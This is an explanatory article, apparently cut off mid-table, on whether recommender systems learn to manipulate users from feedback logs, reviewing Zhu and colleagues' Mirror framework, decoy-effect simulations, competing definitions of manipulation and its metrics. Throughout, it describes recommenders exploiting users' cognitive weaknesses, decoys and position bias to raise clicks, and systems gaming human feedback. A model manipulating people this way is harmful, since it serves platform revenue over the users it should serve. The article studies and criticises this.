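# Whether recommender systems inherit manipulation from their training feedback

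## How recommenders learn from feedback, and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a particular person will see from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, suggest films on Netflix and songs on Spotify, and rank products on Amazon. Most of them learn what to show from how people responded to earlier recommendations, such as what they clicked, how they rated it and how long they watched. If an earlier version of the system won clicks by exploiting weaknesses in how people choose, a new version that learns from those clicks may do the same, even though nobody designed it to.

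### From the stock of items to the next model

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes how a platform usually chooses what to show. The platform removes items that break its rules, then uses a method that needs little computation to narrow the rest, sometimes billions of items, to a set of candidates. A ranking model gives each candidate a score for this user at this moment. Finally, the platform rearranges the best-scoring candidates, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen. The list the user sees at one time is called the slate.

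The score usually adds up predictions of what the user will do. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) reproduces a simplified formula for a social media feed that multiplies the probability of a like by 1, a comment by 3 and a share by 10, and the probability that the post is clickbait by −10. Clickbait scores well on predicted clicks, so platforms that want less of it have to add an explicit penalty.

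The platform logs what the user does with the slate and trains the next version of the models on that log. The logging strategy is the rule or model that chose what users saw while the log was being collected. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding or Manipulation* that the logging strategy is usually a recommender the platform deployed earlier, which was itself trained on an older log.

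A log records little about each user, and a model trained on it can absorb its gaps. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve manipulation. Its datasets hold only one "next item" per user, so a common form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) treats every other candidate as a mistake, including items that similar people go on to choose. On a set of Amazon reviews of office products, the share of users whose next item appeared among the model's top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7% after this training.

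Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, observed the cycle on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. A random tenth of users could receive the boost, and each got at most one boosted clip in a feed of roughly 400 videos a day. During the campaign, their late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and eight weeks after the boost ended it was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in their feeds was also about 4% higher than in the control group's, in relative terms, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower.

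Luo and colleagues conclude that the viewers' responses had retrained the recommender. They infer this from what the feed later served, which is indirect evidence but hard to explain if only the viewers had changed. They interpret the episode as the system learning that viewers wanted more celebrity content than it had been serving. That interpretation is plausible but generous, since the campaign was meant to promote sleep and instead kept people up.

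### What a model can see, and what a test can show

How much a model can learn about exploitation depends partly on what it takes into account. A point-wise model scores each item independently of the others in the slate. *E2E-GRec* (2025) notes that such models have long been common in industry, and *TGR* (2026) describes a newly deployed production ranker that still outputs one score per item. The feed code that X released in January 2026 works similarly. According to codepointer's walk-through, *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the code stops candidate posts from affecting one another's scores, and a later step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

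A re-ranking model reorders the top of the ranked list, taking into account how the items affect one another. *GReF* (2025) presents one that runs at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Modeling these effects matters for exploitation because many weaknesses in human choice depend on comparison. For example, a re-ranking model can learn that people click on a hotel more often when it appears next to a worse one. A point-wise model, which scores each item separately, can't represent this effect, but it will still score the hotel higher if the log nearly always shows it next to a worse one.

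Some companies now combine candidate generation and ranking in one model. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that in a live test at Yandex Music, a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. According to Chen and colleagues, the newer generative models still usually pass their candidates to a separate ranker. Merging the stages does not by itself stop one model's choices from affecting the next model's training data.

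Engineers test recommenders offline and online. In an offline test, they hold back part of the log and check how high the model ranks the items that users clicked. In an online test, they show the model's recommendations to users and measure how they respond, usually by the click-through rate (CTR), the share of shown items that users click.

Offline tests treat the clicks that the old logging strategy produced as the right answers, so a model scores well for reproducing that strategy's tricks. Online tests avoid this, but clicks may rise either because the system understands its users better or because it has become better at using their bounded rationality. This is a term from behavioural economics for the fact that people try to choose well but have limited memory, attention and time. Because of those limits, things that shouldn't matter sway them, such as the first price they saw. Zhu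 and colleagues built their study around the ambiguity between these two explanations for a rise in clicks.

Separating the two explanations requires knowing what users wanted before they saw any recommendations, which ordinary logs do not record. Zhu and colleagues therefore work with user simulators, programs that stand in for users and return clicks. They show the simulated user each item alone, before any recommendation, and record how likely a click is, which they call the user's initial preference. Simulators also let them avoid experiments on a live platform, which could cost the company revenue.

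### Three ways for exploitation to get in

The logging strategy can distort click rates just through which items it shows and where. Suppose a booking site puts the hotels that pay it the highest commission at the top of the page. People look at the top more than at the bottom; in one of their simulations, Zhu and colleagues set the chance that a user looks at the first, second and third positions at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose also that travellers like two hotels equally, and that half of those who see either hotel click on it. Out of a hundred visits, the hotel in first place gets 50 clicks and the hotel in third place gets 30. A model that ignores position will wrongly estimate that travellers much prefer the hotel with the high commission. The travellers clicked sincerely and their tastes did not change, but the site's commercial preference now appears in the data as theirs.

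A recommender can also distort feedback by influencing the ratings people give. For example, a film service displays the prediction "you would give this 4.5 stars", and a viewer who would otherwise have given three stars gives four. The service then records the four as the viewer's opinion. Correcting for position doesn't fix this, because the error is in the rating, not in how often people saw the film listed.

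The remaining route is that a model can discover exploitation because its objective rewards it, even if the log has no faults. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that maximises engagement and steers people into a long video series. After several hours, viewers carry on to the end because they don't want to waste the time they have already spent, and each episode they watch adds to the system's reward.

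Only the hotel and the film rating are cases of inheritance. A rough way to tell inheritance from discovery is to imagine replacing the log with a clean one. The bias towards the hotel and the inflated rating would disappear, but the incentive to trap people in the video series would remain. Carroll and colleagues make much the same distinction between systems that imitate manipulative behaviour in their training data and systems that game human feedback.

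On a live platform, the line between discovering a trick and inheriting one blurs quickly. Once a model has discovered a trick and the platform has deployed it, the trick shapes the next log, and later models can inherit it. Carroll and colleagues add that this doesn't require a model that plans ahead, since repeatedly retraining and tuning models and keeping the profitable versions may have a similar effect. Their evidence from real platforms is modest. They cite the spread of clickbait and angry posts, and companies' efforts to demote them, as signs that systems may have learned to exploit their users. They also grant that supply and demand for such posts probably explain part of the spread.

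### Competing definitions

Whether any of this counts as manipulation is disputed, and Zhu and colleagues give two accounts of the term. In the first version of their paper, from October 2022, they described a system exploiting "psychological weaknesses and biases", intentionally or not, to do better on online metrics. The revised version keeps that description and adds a formal assumption that a recommender has manipulated a user if the user's preferences during use differ from those before it and the change raises the platform's revenue, for example through more clicks.

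The assumption fits the measures that the paper had used from the start. Applying it only requires comparing preferences before and after and counting clicks, without identifying a psychological weakness. But the assumption is much broader than the description it accompanies, because it does not require exploitation.

Both versions leave intent aside. Zhu and colleagues argue that outsiders can hardly tell whether a neural network manipulates by design or through patterns in its data, and that the user suffers the same harm either way. Carroll and colleagues are less sure that intent can go. They analyse manipulation along four lines:

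- Incentives: would influencing the person have raised the system's reward in training?
- Intent: does the system behave as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective?
- Covertness: how far is the person unaware of the attempt?
- Harm: would the person have been better off, on balance, without it?

They do not combine these into a definition. They argue that a definition that leaves out intent would include accidents, because a system trying out random actions may do something covert and harmful once and never again. Including intent would require measuring it, and there is no agreed way to do that.

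The intent requirement fits inherited manipulation especially poorly. The model that ranks the high-commission hotel first predicts clicks from a skewed record, which does not resemble planning. If manipulation requires a plan, much of what a model could inherit is excluded by definition, even though travellers are served just as badly. Zhu and colleagues have the stronger case on this point. Carroll and colleagues partly concede it when they observe that one cannot infer a system's incentives from its objective alone, since imitated manipulation comes from the training data.

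Brown draws on the philosophy of authenticity to ask whether users would endorse the desires that the system acts on. The idea goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A smoker who longs to quit has a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire to be rid of that desire. Brown argues that recommenders act on first-order desires and do not detect second-order ones. If someone scrolling through a feed stops at a video for twelve seconds, the log entry is the same whether they enjoy such videos, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it but could not look away, or stopped because their spouse started talking to them.

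Ashton and Franklin (2022) reach a similar view from computer science in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so a recommender that removed the dislike would be helping. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. Ashton and Franklin disagree, holding that a person can know exactly how a system is influencing them and still be manipulated by it.

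### The listener who comes to love jazz

Suppose a listener starts the year listening to pop. A music service suggests a jazz record, then a few more, all well chosen. By December she listens mostly to jazz, plays more music than she used to, and is delighted with the change.

This counts as manipulation under the formal assumption of Zhu and colleagues, because her preferences changed during use and the platform gained from the change. Carroll and colleagues had complained that Zhu and colleagues treat "any significant change in preference" as manipulation. That summary leaves out the revenue condition, but the condition doesn't exclude the listener's case, since a platform that depends on engagement earns money from her new enthusiasm just as it would from a compulsion. Zhu and colleagues' looser description of manipulation, as exploiting weaknesses, correctly excludes her case, because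 recommending good records doesn't exploit a weakness.

Carroll and colleagues' four questions have mixed answers here. The service had an incentive. Whether it had intent depends on how its model works, since a model that scores one song at a time planned nothing, while one that optimises over months might have. The influence was somewhat covert, because she probably has no idea why the first record was recommended. But it did her no harm, so it was not manipulation under any definition that requires harm. A stricter view, which Carroll and colleagues describe and reject, counts all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Under that view, a service that set out to teach her jazz would be manipulating her even if she had asked for lessons.

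*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thinking or feelings to steer them in ways that "primarily serve system or designer objectives" over their reflective interests. This case also falls outside that definition, though less clearly, because both sides gain and the judgment depends largely on how "primarily" is interpreted.

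Brown's question gives the most natural verdict on the jazz listener. She is glad to love jazz, so the service is acting on a desire she endorses. Brown also accepts that recommendations can teach people something about themselves, and cites a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting. The same question distinguishes the jazz listener from a man who watches quarrels until two in the morning and despises himself for it, although their logs may look alike.

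But her endorsement came after the recommendations. In January she had no wish to love jazz, and a system that can change what people like might also change which tastes they are glad to have. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this gap in their proposal and leave open how easily a recommender could exploit it. It would help to ask people beforehand what they want from the service, and to ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest both, but warn that platforms have a conflict of interest in acting on the answers.

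The easiest definition to compute misclassifies the jazz listener, and the definition that classifies her correctly requires information that clicks don't contain. How much this weakens the experiments of Zhu and colleagues depends on their time scale. When a simulated user sees a single slate and picks a worse option because of how the slate is arranged, it is fair to call this manipulation, because no new taste has had time to form. Over a session of many rounds, a shift in preference could reflect exploitation or a new taste like the jazz listener's, and we can't tell which from the size of the shift.

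## How the degree of manipulation is measured

To test whether a model picks up manipulation from its training log, Zhu and colleagues needed to vary the amount of manipulation in the log while keeping the users the same. Their framework, Mirror, does this with simulated users. Its central component is an action model, a function that takes a user, an item and the slate around the item, and returns the probability of a click. They wrote this function by hand for two of their four experiments and trained it on real logs for the other two.

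### The four stages of Mirror

The first stage records each simulated user's initial preferences by showing them every available item alone. The K highest-scoring items are the user's favourites. Showing items alone removes the influence of the other items in the slate and of anything the user saw earlier. Zhu and colleagues measure only these two influences, so their measures would not detect the effect of a misleading thumbnail, which is just as strong when the item appears alone.

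In the second stage, two strategies collect training data by recommending items and logging the clicks. The unbiased strategy ranks items by the user's initial preferences, while the manipulative strategy arranges them to get the most clicks, regardless of those preferences. Zhu and colleagues then mix the two logs. A mix ratio of 0.3 means that the manipulative strategy collected 30% of the data.

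They chose mixing because it would be hard to design a series of strategies, each slightly more manipulative than the last. But mixing makes the logs less realistic. A moderately manipulative recommender on a real platform is probably moderately manipulative on most pages, whereas a mixed log combines clean pages with pages that are as manipulative as the strategy can make them. A model might respond differently to the two kinds of log.

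In the third stage, they train a recommender on the mixed log. It learns from clicks and observable features, without access to the probabilities behind the clicks. They then have it rank items for the same users who produced the log, so the experiment does not test how it would treat new users. In the fourth stage, they compare what the users clicked with the users' initial preferences.

### Clicks, favourites and the Manipulation Score

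Mirror calculates the CTR of a slate from the click probabilities of its items. The favourite click ratio (FCTR) is the share of expected clicks that fall on favourites:

CTR = total click probability of all items ÷ number of items

FCTR = total click probability of the favourites ÷ total click probability of all items

The first version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues gives an example with three items, whose click probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Only the second is a favourite. The probabilities add up to 1.8, so the CTR is 1.8 ÷ 3 = 0.6 and the FCTR is 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 0.5.

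FCTR depends on which items count as favourites. If the first item also counted as a favourite, the FCTR of the same slate would be 0.78. The paper also equates FCTR with the average share of favourites among the clicks users make, which is slightly different. If the three clicks are independent, and a visit without clicks counts as zero, that average is about 0.56 rather than 0.5.

Neither measure can identify manipulation alone. CTR can't separate understanding from exploitation, and FCTR may fall simply because a model understands its users worse. The Manipulation Score therefore compares a ranking with an unbiased ranking of the same items. Write C and F for the CTR and FCTR of the ranking under test, and C₀ and F₀ for those of the unbiased ranking. Then

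Manipulation Score = exp( max{(F₀ − F) ÷ (F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀) ÷ (C + C₀), 0} )

The first term grows as favourites' share of the clicks falls, and the second grows as the platform gains clicks. If tied items produce several unbiased rankings, F₀ is the lowest FCTR among them and C₀ the highest CTR, so that ties don't inflate the score. The score ranges from 1 (no manipulation) to e² (about 7.4). Doubling the clicks or halving FCTR, with the other unchanged, gives a score of 1.40.

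In the three-item example, suppose that putting the favourite first would have produced click probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.3. That unbiased ranking has a CTR of 0.55 and an FCTR of 0.576. The original slate gets slightly more clicks than this, but a smaller share of them go to the favourite. The two terms are 0.070 and 0.043, so the score is exp(0.113), or 1.12.

The paper's text below the formula, in both versions, wrongly describes the score as rising with FCTR and falling with CTR. The formula correctly does the reverse.

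The other mistake is in the definition of unbiased rankings. Zhu and colleagues describe these rankings as following the user's initial preferences, but the printed definition only requires click probabilities to fall from top to bottom when the whole slate is displayed. The first version of the paper includes a slate that makes one transport option look good by placing a worse one next to it. Zhu and colleagues present this slate as an example of manipulation, but its click probabilities are 0.39, 0.21 and 0.19, so it would count as unbiased and score 1 under the printed definition.

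### The share of the gap, and why a clean log matters

CTR and FCTR move over different ranges in different experiments, which makes raw differences hard to compare. The share of the gap puts them on one scale. It expresses how far a trained model has moved from the unbiased strategy's value towards the manipulative strategy's:

share of the gap = (model − unbiased) ÷ (manipulative − unbiased)

Zhu and colleagues do not use this ratio, but anyone can calculate it from their tables. In their experiment with search results, the unbiased strategy has an FCTR of 0.8383 and the manipulative strategy 0.5500, a gap of 0.2883. DeepFM, a point-wise model, has an FCTR of 0.7467 when trained at a mix ratio of 0.5. That is 0.0916 below the unbiased strategy, or 32% of the gap. For CTR, the same calculation gives 14%.

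A model that predicts badly will also place favourites too low, so its FCTR will fall even if it has not learned to manipulate. DeepFM's result therefore doesn't show that it inherited a third of the manipulation in its log. A fair test of inheritance needs the result at mix ratio 0, where the same model learns only from the unbiased strategy. If DeepFM covered 25% of the gap even then, the manipulative data would account for only the remaining 7 percentage points.

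Measuring clicks does not solve the problem, because an unbiased ranking puts favourites first, which isn't necessarily the order that gets the most clicks. A careless shuffle might therefore gain clicks as well as lose favourites. The clean comparison is also unavailable for the sessions that Zhu and colleagues simulated from game logs, where the lowest mix ratio they report is 0.2.

### Errors that do not cancel

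The Manipulation Score also replaces negative terms with zero, so random prediction errors can raise the score, and errors in the other direction don't offset them. Suppose a model makes random mistakes, and the FCTR term is 0.1 on one slate and −0.1 on the next. On average the model has done no harm to favourites, but the first slate scores 1.105 and the second scores 1, for an average of about 1.05.

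The published figures are consistent with this. DeepFM's reported score in the search experiment is 1.1217, but putting its average CTR and FCTR into the formula gives about 1.073, which removes 40% of the apparent manipulation. The same recalculation lowers the manipulative strategy's score from 1.384 to 1.339, which removes 12%. The reported and recalculated scores would differ somewhat anyway, because an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Still, the cut-off should inflate the score of an error-prone model more than that of a strategy that consistently pushes in one direction.

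Adding the two terms also departs from the revised paper's formal assumption that manipulation requires both a change in preferences and a gain for the platform, because a ranking that loses both favourites and clicks still scores above 1. In the search experiment, the highest-scoring trained model received fewer clicks than the runner-up, and Zhu and colleagues cite it as a case where losing favourites was not effective manipulation. Reporting CTR and FCTR separately avoids both problems but does not give a single number.

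### How far a list of favourites has moved

For sessions of many rounds, Zhu and colleagues also measure how the simulated user's tastes change. After each round, they rank the items the user would now be most likely to click if each appeared alone, and compare this ranking with the one from before the session using rank-biased overlap (RBO). Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed RBO in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* for rankings that are incomplete or share only some items.

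RBO compares the lists at every depth. Let A₁ be 1 if both lists have the same first item and 0 otherwise, let A₂ be the fraction of the top two items that the lists share, and so on. A parameter p between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the weights shrink further down:

Preference Shift = 1 − RBO = 1 − (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

If a user's first and second favourites swap places and nothing else changes, A₁ is 0 and every later A is 1, so the shift is 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.5 when p is 0.5. If the ninth and tenth favourites swap instead, the shift at p = 0.9 is less than 0.005.

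Zhu and colleagues give neither the value of p nor the length of the lists when they describe their experiments. Readers can compare the strategies within an experiment, but a shift of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of someone's tastes have changed.

The formula also sums over infinitely many depths, but the lists are finite. Stopping the sum at the tenth item with p at 0.9 would give two identical lists a shift of 0.35. Webber and colleagues provided an extrapolated score for finite lists, and *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) uses it to study recommenders built on language models.

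Two other features of that study could be added to Mirror. The study mainly measures how much a list changes when the request contains a cue about the user's identity. For comparison, it measures how much the list changes when the request is only reworded, using three paraphrases. It also separately measures the direction in which the list moved. Preference Shift doesn't measure direction, so it can have the same value for a user who has moved towards clickbait and one who has moved away from it.

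A baseline matters for Mirror too, because even the unbiased strategy produced a shift of 0.65 in the game sessions. One can subtract this shift, as Zhu and colleagues do in one of their graphs, or estimate how tastes would drift without a recommender, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

Ties also complicate rank-biased overlap (RBO). In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) found ties in 72% of the search rankings they examined from the TREC web evaluations. Breaking ties at random adds noise, while breaking them by document number makes two lists look more alike than they are, because tied items appear in the same order in both. The choice between these methods changed RBO by more than the usual two-decimal rounding in 10% of the TREC comparisons and 66% of comparisons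 between artificial lists.

The way the program breaks ties may affect the hand-written session experiment. Its hundred documents belong to ten topics, and the simulated user has one preference per topic. If clicks depend on the topic alone, the documents tie in groups of ten. The shifts in that experiment are all about 0.02 or less, so even a small effect from tie-breaking could matter. Corsi and Urbano provide a version of RBO that averages over every possible order of the tied items, which would remove the arbitrary choice.

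### A click on a lone item is still a click

Mirror's way of identifying favourites has a flaw that better arithmetic would not fix, because Zhu and colleagues assume that users' actions truly reflect what they prefer at that moment. Suppose that nine in ten users click on a lurid headline when it appears alone, and that most of those who click regret it. Mirror will record the headline as a favourite, so a recommender that promotes it will have a higher FCTR, and may have a lower Manipulation Score, than one that leaves it out. The unbiased strategy would promote it too, so a log with a mix ratio of 0 can still be full of clickbait, even though it contains no manipulation through the order of items.

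Other researchers criticize engagement signals in general for the same reason. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) calls them "often only a crude proxy for user utility". *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) gives each item two values, one for how much it enriches the user and one for how much it tempts them. Neither can be observed directly, but the paper lists ways to infer what users value from signals such as return visits, survey answers about particular items, and use of a button to see less of something. Signals like these could replace the single-item click in Mirror's first stage, but they would need checking for the same fault, because people also come back to things they wish they could give up.

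What people click on can differ from what they endorse when asked. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24, who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When the participants arranged a feed for an invented person, they judged the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. The study doesn't show how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded four people who didn't have it.

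*Compass* (2026) measures a recommender against its users' stated wishes. Users of a video feed wrote down what they wanted to see more of and what they wanted to avoid, and the researchers labelled each video accordingly. Videos labelled "avoid" made up 6.5% of what people watched with the Compass system and 19.0% with the comparison system. Unlike FCTR, this measure would count the lurid headline against the recommender if the user had asked to avoid such things. But the study had only 15 participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.082). The measure also relies on people listing their temptations, and they can only list the ones they have noticed.

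### Measuring a real platform

In a simulation, the researcher has everything the measures require. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that individual users of a real platform cannot access the complete catalogue or the raw output of the ranking model. Calculating the Manipulation Score also requires predicting how someone would have responded to a ranking they never saw. Carroll and colleagues add that companies have no obvious incentive to allow independent scrutiny, and that studying a deployed system typically breaches its user agreement.

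Researchers outside a platform can do part of this measurement with a browser extension. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Budak, Kamin and Rutherford, 2026), volunteers installed one that intercepted the traffic between their browser and Facebook, X or Reddit. The researchers used it to rearrange people's feeds and record how they responded, while a control group's feeds passed through unchanged. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. An extension like this can compare how real people respond to two orders of the same posts, which is the core of what Mirror does in simulation. It can't supply a list of the posts in the whole catalogue that a person would have liked best.

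*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applies a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to Amazon's book recommender to examine whether changing their preferences has become harder for users over time. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) measures "reachability", how far users can alter their own recommendations by changing their history, and "stability", how little those recommendations change when other people's histories do. In its experiments, adding randomness gave users more control over their own recommendations but also gave other people more influence over them.

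These measures don't require knowing what someone originally wanted, but they address a different concern, since a recommender could be easy to steer and still exploit its users on every slate. The causal audit also requires running the model on altered histories, which outsiders usually can't do.

Even a platform's own records may not be enough to measure manipulation. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited a news app using 1,583 user profiles and six months of internal logs. Park kept users' stated interests separate from what the app recommended and what they clicked, and also compared the results with chance, a safeguard that the Manipulation Score lacks. Of the clicks that Park could match to a recommendation list from the same day, 11.29% were on articles in that list, compared with 9.13% expected by chance.

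The logs did not record whether the recommendation came before the click. The app asked people for their interests when they signed up and let them revise their answers later, but the available records held only the latest version. Park therefore could not tell what users had wanted before the recommendations began.

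## Transport options with a decoy: a simulated user and mixed training data

In the simplest of their four experiments, Zhu and colleagues simulate a single user who chooses between ways to travel that differ only in time and price. They wrote the user's preferences, so they know what the user wanted before any recommendation. The only weakness they built in is the decoy effect.

Suppose a traveller is torn between a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap coach. The operator adds a second coach that is slower than the first and costs more. Nobody has a reason to take it, but the first coach now looks like a bargain, and some people who would have taken the train take the first coach instead. The second coach is the decoy, and the first is its target. The decoy has to be worse than the target in every respect but better than the train in at least one (here, price). *Adding Asymmetrically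 Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) introduced the effect to research on consumers.

### A user who dislikes regret

Zhu and colleagues produce the effect with a random-regret model. The user regrets an option to the extent that the other options are faster or cheaper, and never gives an option credit for being better than the rest:

regret of option i = sum, over every other option j that the user looks at, of max(timeᵢ − timeⱼ, 0) + max(priceᵢ − priceⱼ, 0)

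chance of a click on i = exp(−regretᵢ) ÷ [exp(−1) + sum of exp(−regret) over all the options looked at]

The term exp(−1) accounts for the possibility that the user clicks on nothing. The full model also has a random error, which Zhu and colleagues set to zero.

An option shown alone has no competitors, so its regret is always zero and this formula would make every lone option equally popular. For lone options they therefore use a second formula, in which a click becomes less likely as time plus price rises. It gives these initial preferences:

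| Option | Time | Price | Chance of a click when shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (d1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50.0% |
| Decoy (d2) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40.1% |
| Fast (d3) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 52.5% |
| Middle (d4) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 51.2% |

The fast option is the user's only favourite. If the user looks at just the fast and cheap options, the fast one has a regret of 0.6, because it costs 0.6 more, and the cheap one has a regret of 0.7, because it takes 0.7 longer. The chance of a click is 39% for the fast option and 35% for the cheap one. If the user also looks at the decoy, the cheap option's regret stays the same, because the decoy is neither faster nor cheaper than it. But the decoy is 0.4 cheaper than the fast option, so the fast option's regret rises to 1.0. The chance of a click becomes 24% for the fast option and 33% for the cheap one, which reverses the user's preference between them.

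This effect is milder than the one Huber and colleagues described, in which a decoy makes people more likely to choose its target. Here the target becomes slightly less popular, and it wins only because the favourite's popularity falls much more. The simulated user also clicks on the decoy 18% of the time.

### The same options in a different order

As in the hotel example, the chances that the user looks at the three positions are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The order therefore affects both which options the user sees and what the user compares them with. The first version of the paper prints the click probabilities for four slates:

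| Order shown | Click probabilities | CTR | FCTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, cheap, decoy | 0.38, 0.24, 0.14 | 0.2559 | 0.4992 |
| Cheap, decoy, fast | 0.39, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.2642 | 0.2415 |
| Fast, middle, cheap | 0.36, 0.28, 0.15 | 0.2663 | 0.4508 |
| Cheap, middle, fast | 0.34, 0.29, 0.17 | 0.2663 | 0.2140 |

(If the user decides separately whether to look at each position, the formulas give slightly different figures, such as 0.34, 0.27 and 0.12 for the first slate. The pattern is the same.)

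Moving the cheap option and its decoy to the top of the slate raises clicks by 3% and halves the share of clicks that go to the favourite. This slate has a Manipulation Score of 1.44 relative to the slate with the favourite first. About 96% of the exponent in that score comes from the drop in the favourite's share of clicks, and the rest comes from the extra clicks.

Both slates include the decoy, but the favourite moves from first place to last. The same move on the two slates without a decoy also halves the favourite's share of clicks, so most of the fall in FCTR comes from position. The decoy gives a recommender that optimises only for clicks an incentive to put the favourite last. Without a decoy, the two orders get exactly the same number of clicks.

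The harm to the user is also smaller than the fall in FCTR suggests. The user judges options by the total of time and price, where lower is better, and the cheap option is almost as good as the fast one (1.0 against 0.9). But FCTR counts every click that shifts from the fast option to the cheap one as the complete loss of a favourite.

### What the models learned

To train models, Zhu and colleagues generated groups of four options like these, randomly varying time and price. The first version of the paper used 50 groups. The revised version used 100 and swapped time and price in half of them so that neither would dominate the total. In each round, the simulated user saw the cheap and fast options from one group, plus either the decoy or the middle option.

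Whenever the decoy was present, the unbiased strategy put the favourite first, while the manipulative strategy put the cheap option and its decoy on top. When the middle option was present instead, both strategies used the two possible orders equally often, so the logs differed only in rounds with a decoy.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models on these logs. DeepFM is a point-wise model, and SetRank is a re-ranking model that uses self-attention, which lets each option on the slate influence the scores of the others.

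For both models, CTR rose and FCTR fell as the mix ratio went from 0 to 1. This is good evidence of inheritance, because only the logging strategy changed and the comparison includes a clean log at mix ratio 0.

DeepFM's results changed smoothly with the mix ratio, while SetRank's jumped. The first version of the paper places the jump between mix ratios of 0.4 and 0.6, and the revised version "somewhere around the mix ratio of 0.4 and 0.8", which could mean one jump or two. When the whole log came from the manipulative strategy, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM, and a smaller share of them went to favourites. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the logging strategy is the main influence on how manipulative a model becomes, and that re-ranking models learn the manipulation more readily because they can take the decoy into account.

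### Why predicting clicks is enough

DeepFM can inherit the pattern without representing the comparison that produces it, as with the hotel that nearly always appears next to a worse one in the log. How much manipulated data this takes can be calculated from the reported click probabilities, although Zhu and colleagues do not make this calculation.

Take a model that knows nothing about positions or neighbours and simply ranks each option by how often users clicked on it in the log. Write m for the mix ratio. In the rounds with a decoy, the cheap option gets an average of 0.24 clicks under the unbiased strategy and 0.39 under the manipulative one, while the fast option gets 0.38 and 0.19. In a mixed log the averages are

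cheap: 0.24(1 − m) + 0.39m = 0.24 + 0.15m

fast: 0.38(1 − m) + 0.19m = 0.38 − 0.19m

The two are equal when m = 0.14 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.41. Above that ratio, the model ranks the cheap option first because it correctly predicts average clicks from a log of slates that somebody else arranged.

The rounds with the middle option delay the change slightly. In those rounds, the cheap option averages 0.245 clicks and the fast one 0.265, regardless of strategy. If these rounds are as common as the ones with a decoy, the cheap option overtakes the fast one at a mix ratio of about 0.47. With or without them, the model ranks the wrong option higher before manipulated slates make up half of the log.

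Correcting for position helps less than one might expect. Dividing each click rate by the chance that the user looked at that position raises the first threshold only from 0.41 to about 0.52. The correction accounts for how often the user saw an option but not for what the user compared it with.

The same arithmetic may explain why DeepFM did not go as far as SetRank. Even when the manipulative strategy has collected the whole log, the decoy averages only 0.21 clicks, compared with almost 0.23 for the fast option across both kinds of round. A model that ranks by average clicks would therefore show the cheap option first, the fast one second and the decoy last. It would inherit the promotion of the cheap option but not the placement of the decoy beside it. According to the formulas of Zhu and colleagues, that order would cause about 55% of the full trick's loss to the user, measured by the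 gap in FCTR between the two strategies, but bring the platform only 30% of the gain, measured by the gap in CTR.

For a single group of options, this kind of model would switch abruptly at the threshold. But DeepFM's curve is an average over all groups, so its smoothness could come from different groups switching at different mix ratios.

SetRank's jump is harder to explain, and Zhu and colleagues do not try to. Perhaps SetRank learned one rule for all slates with a decoy and so switched most groups together. If there was a second jump at a higher mix ratio, it might have happened because the decoy overtakes the fast option at a ratio of about 0.92 in the rounds with a decoy. Ranking by clicks reproduces the full manipulative order only after that point. Both explanations are guesses, because the paper presents the results as a graph without analysing individual groups.

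### Decoys in real search results

All of this depends on a simulated user that Zhu and colleagues designed to fall for decoys. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same weakness in real people, using logs from three laboratory studies in which participants researched set topics with Chinese commercial search engines. The logs cover 24 topics and 841 search sessions in total.

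Chen and colleagues looked for decoys that occurred naturally in these results. Each decoy and its target had to be similar in content and within five places of each other on the results page, and outside assessors had to have rated the decoy as clearly less relevant. For comparison, they picked pages that resembled a target but had no decoy.

Because targets and comparison pages tended to appear at different positions, Chen and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for position, task and participant. The last column of the table converts its coefficients (0.363, 0.217 and 0.879) into odds:

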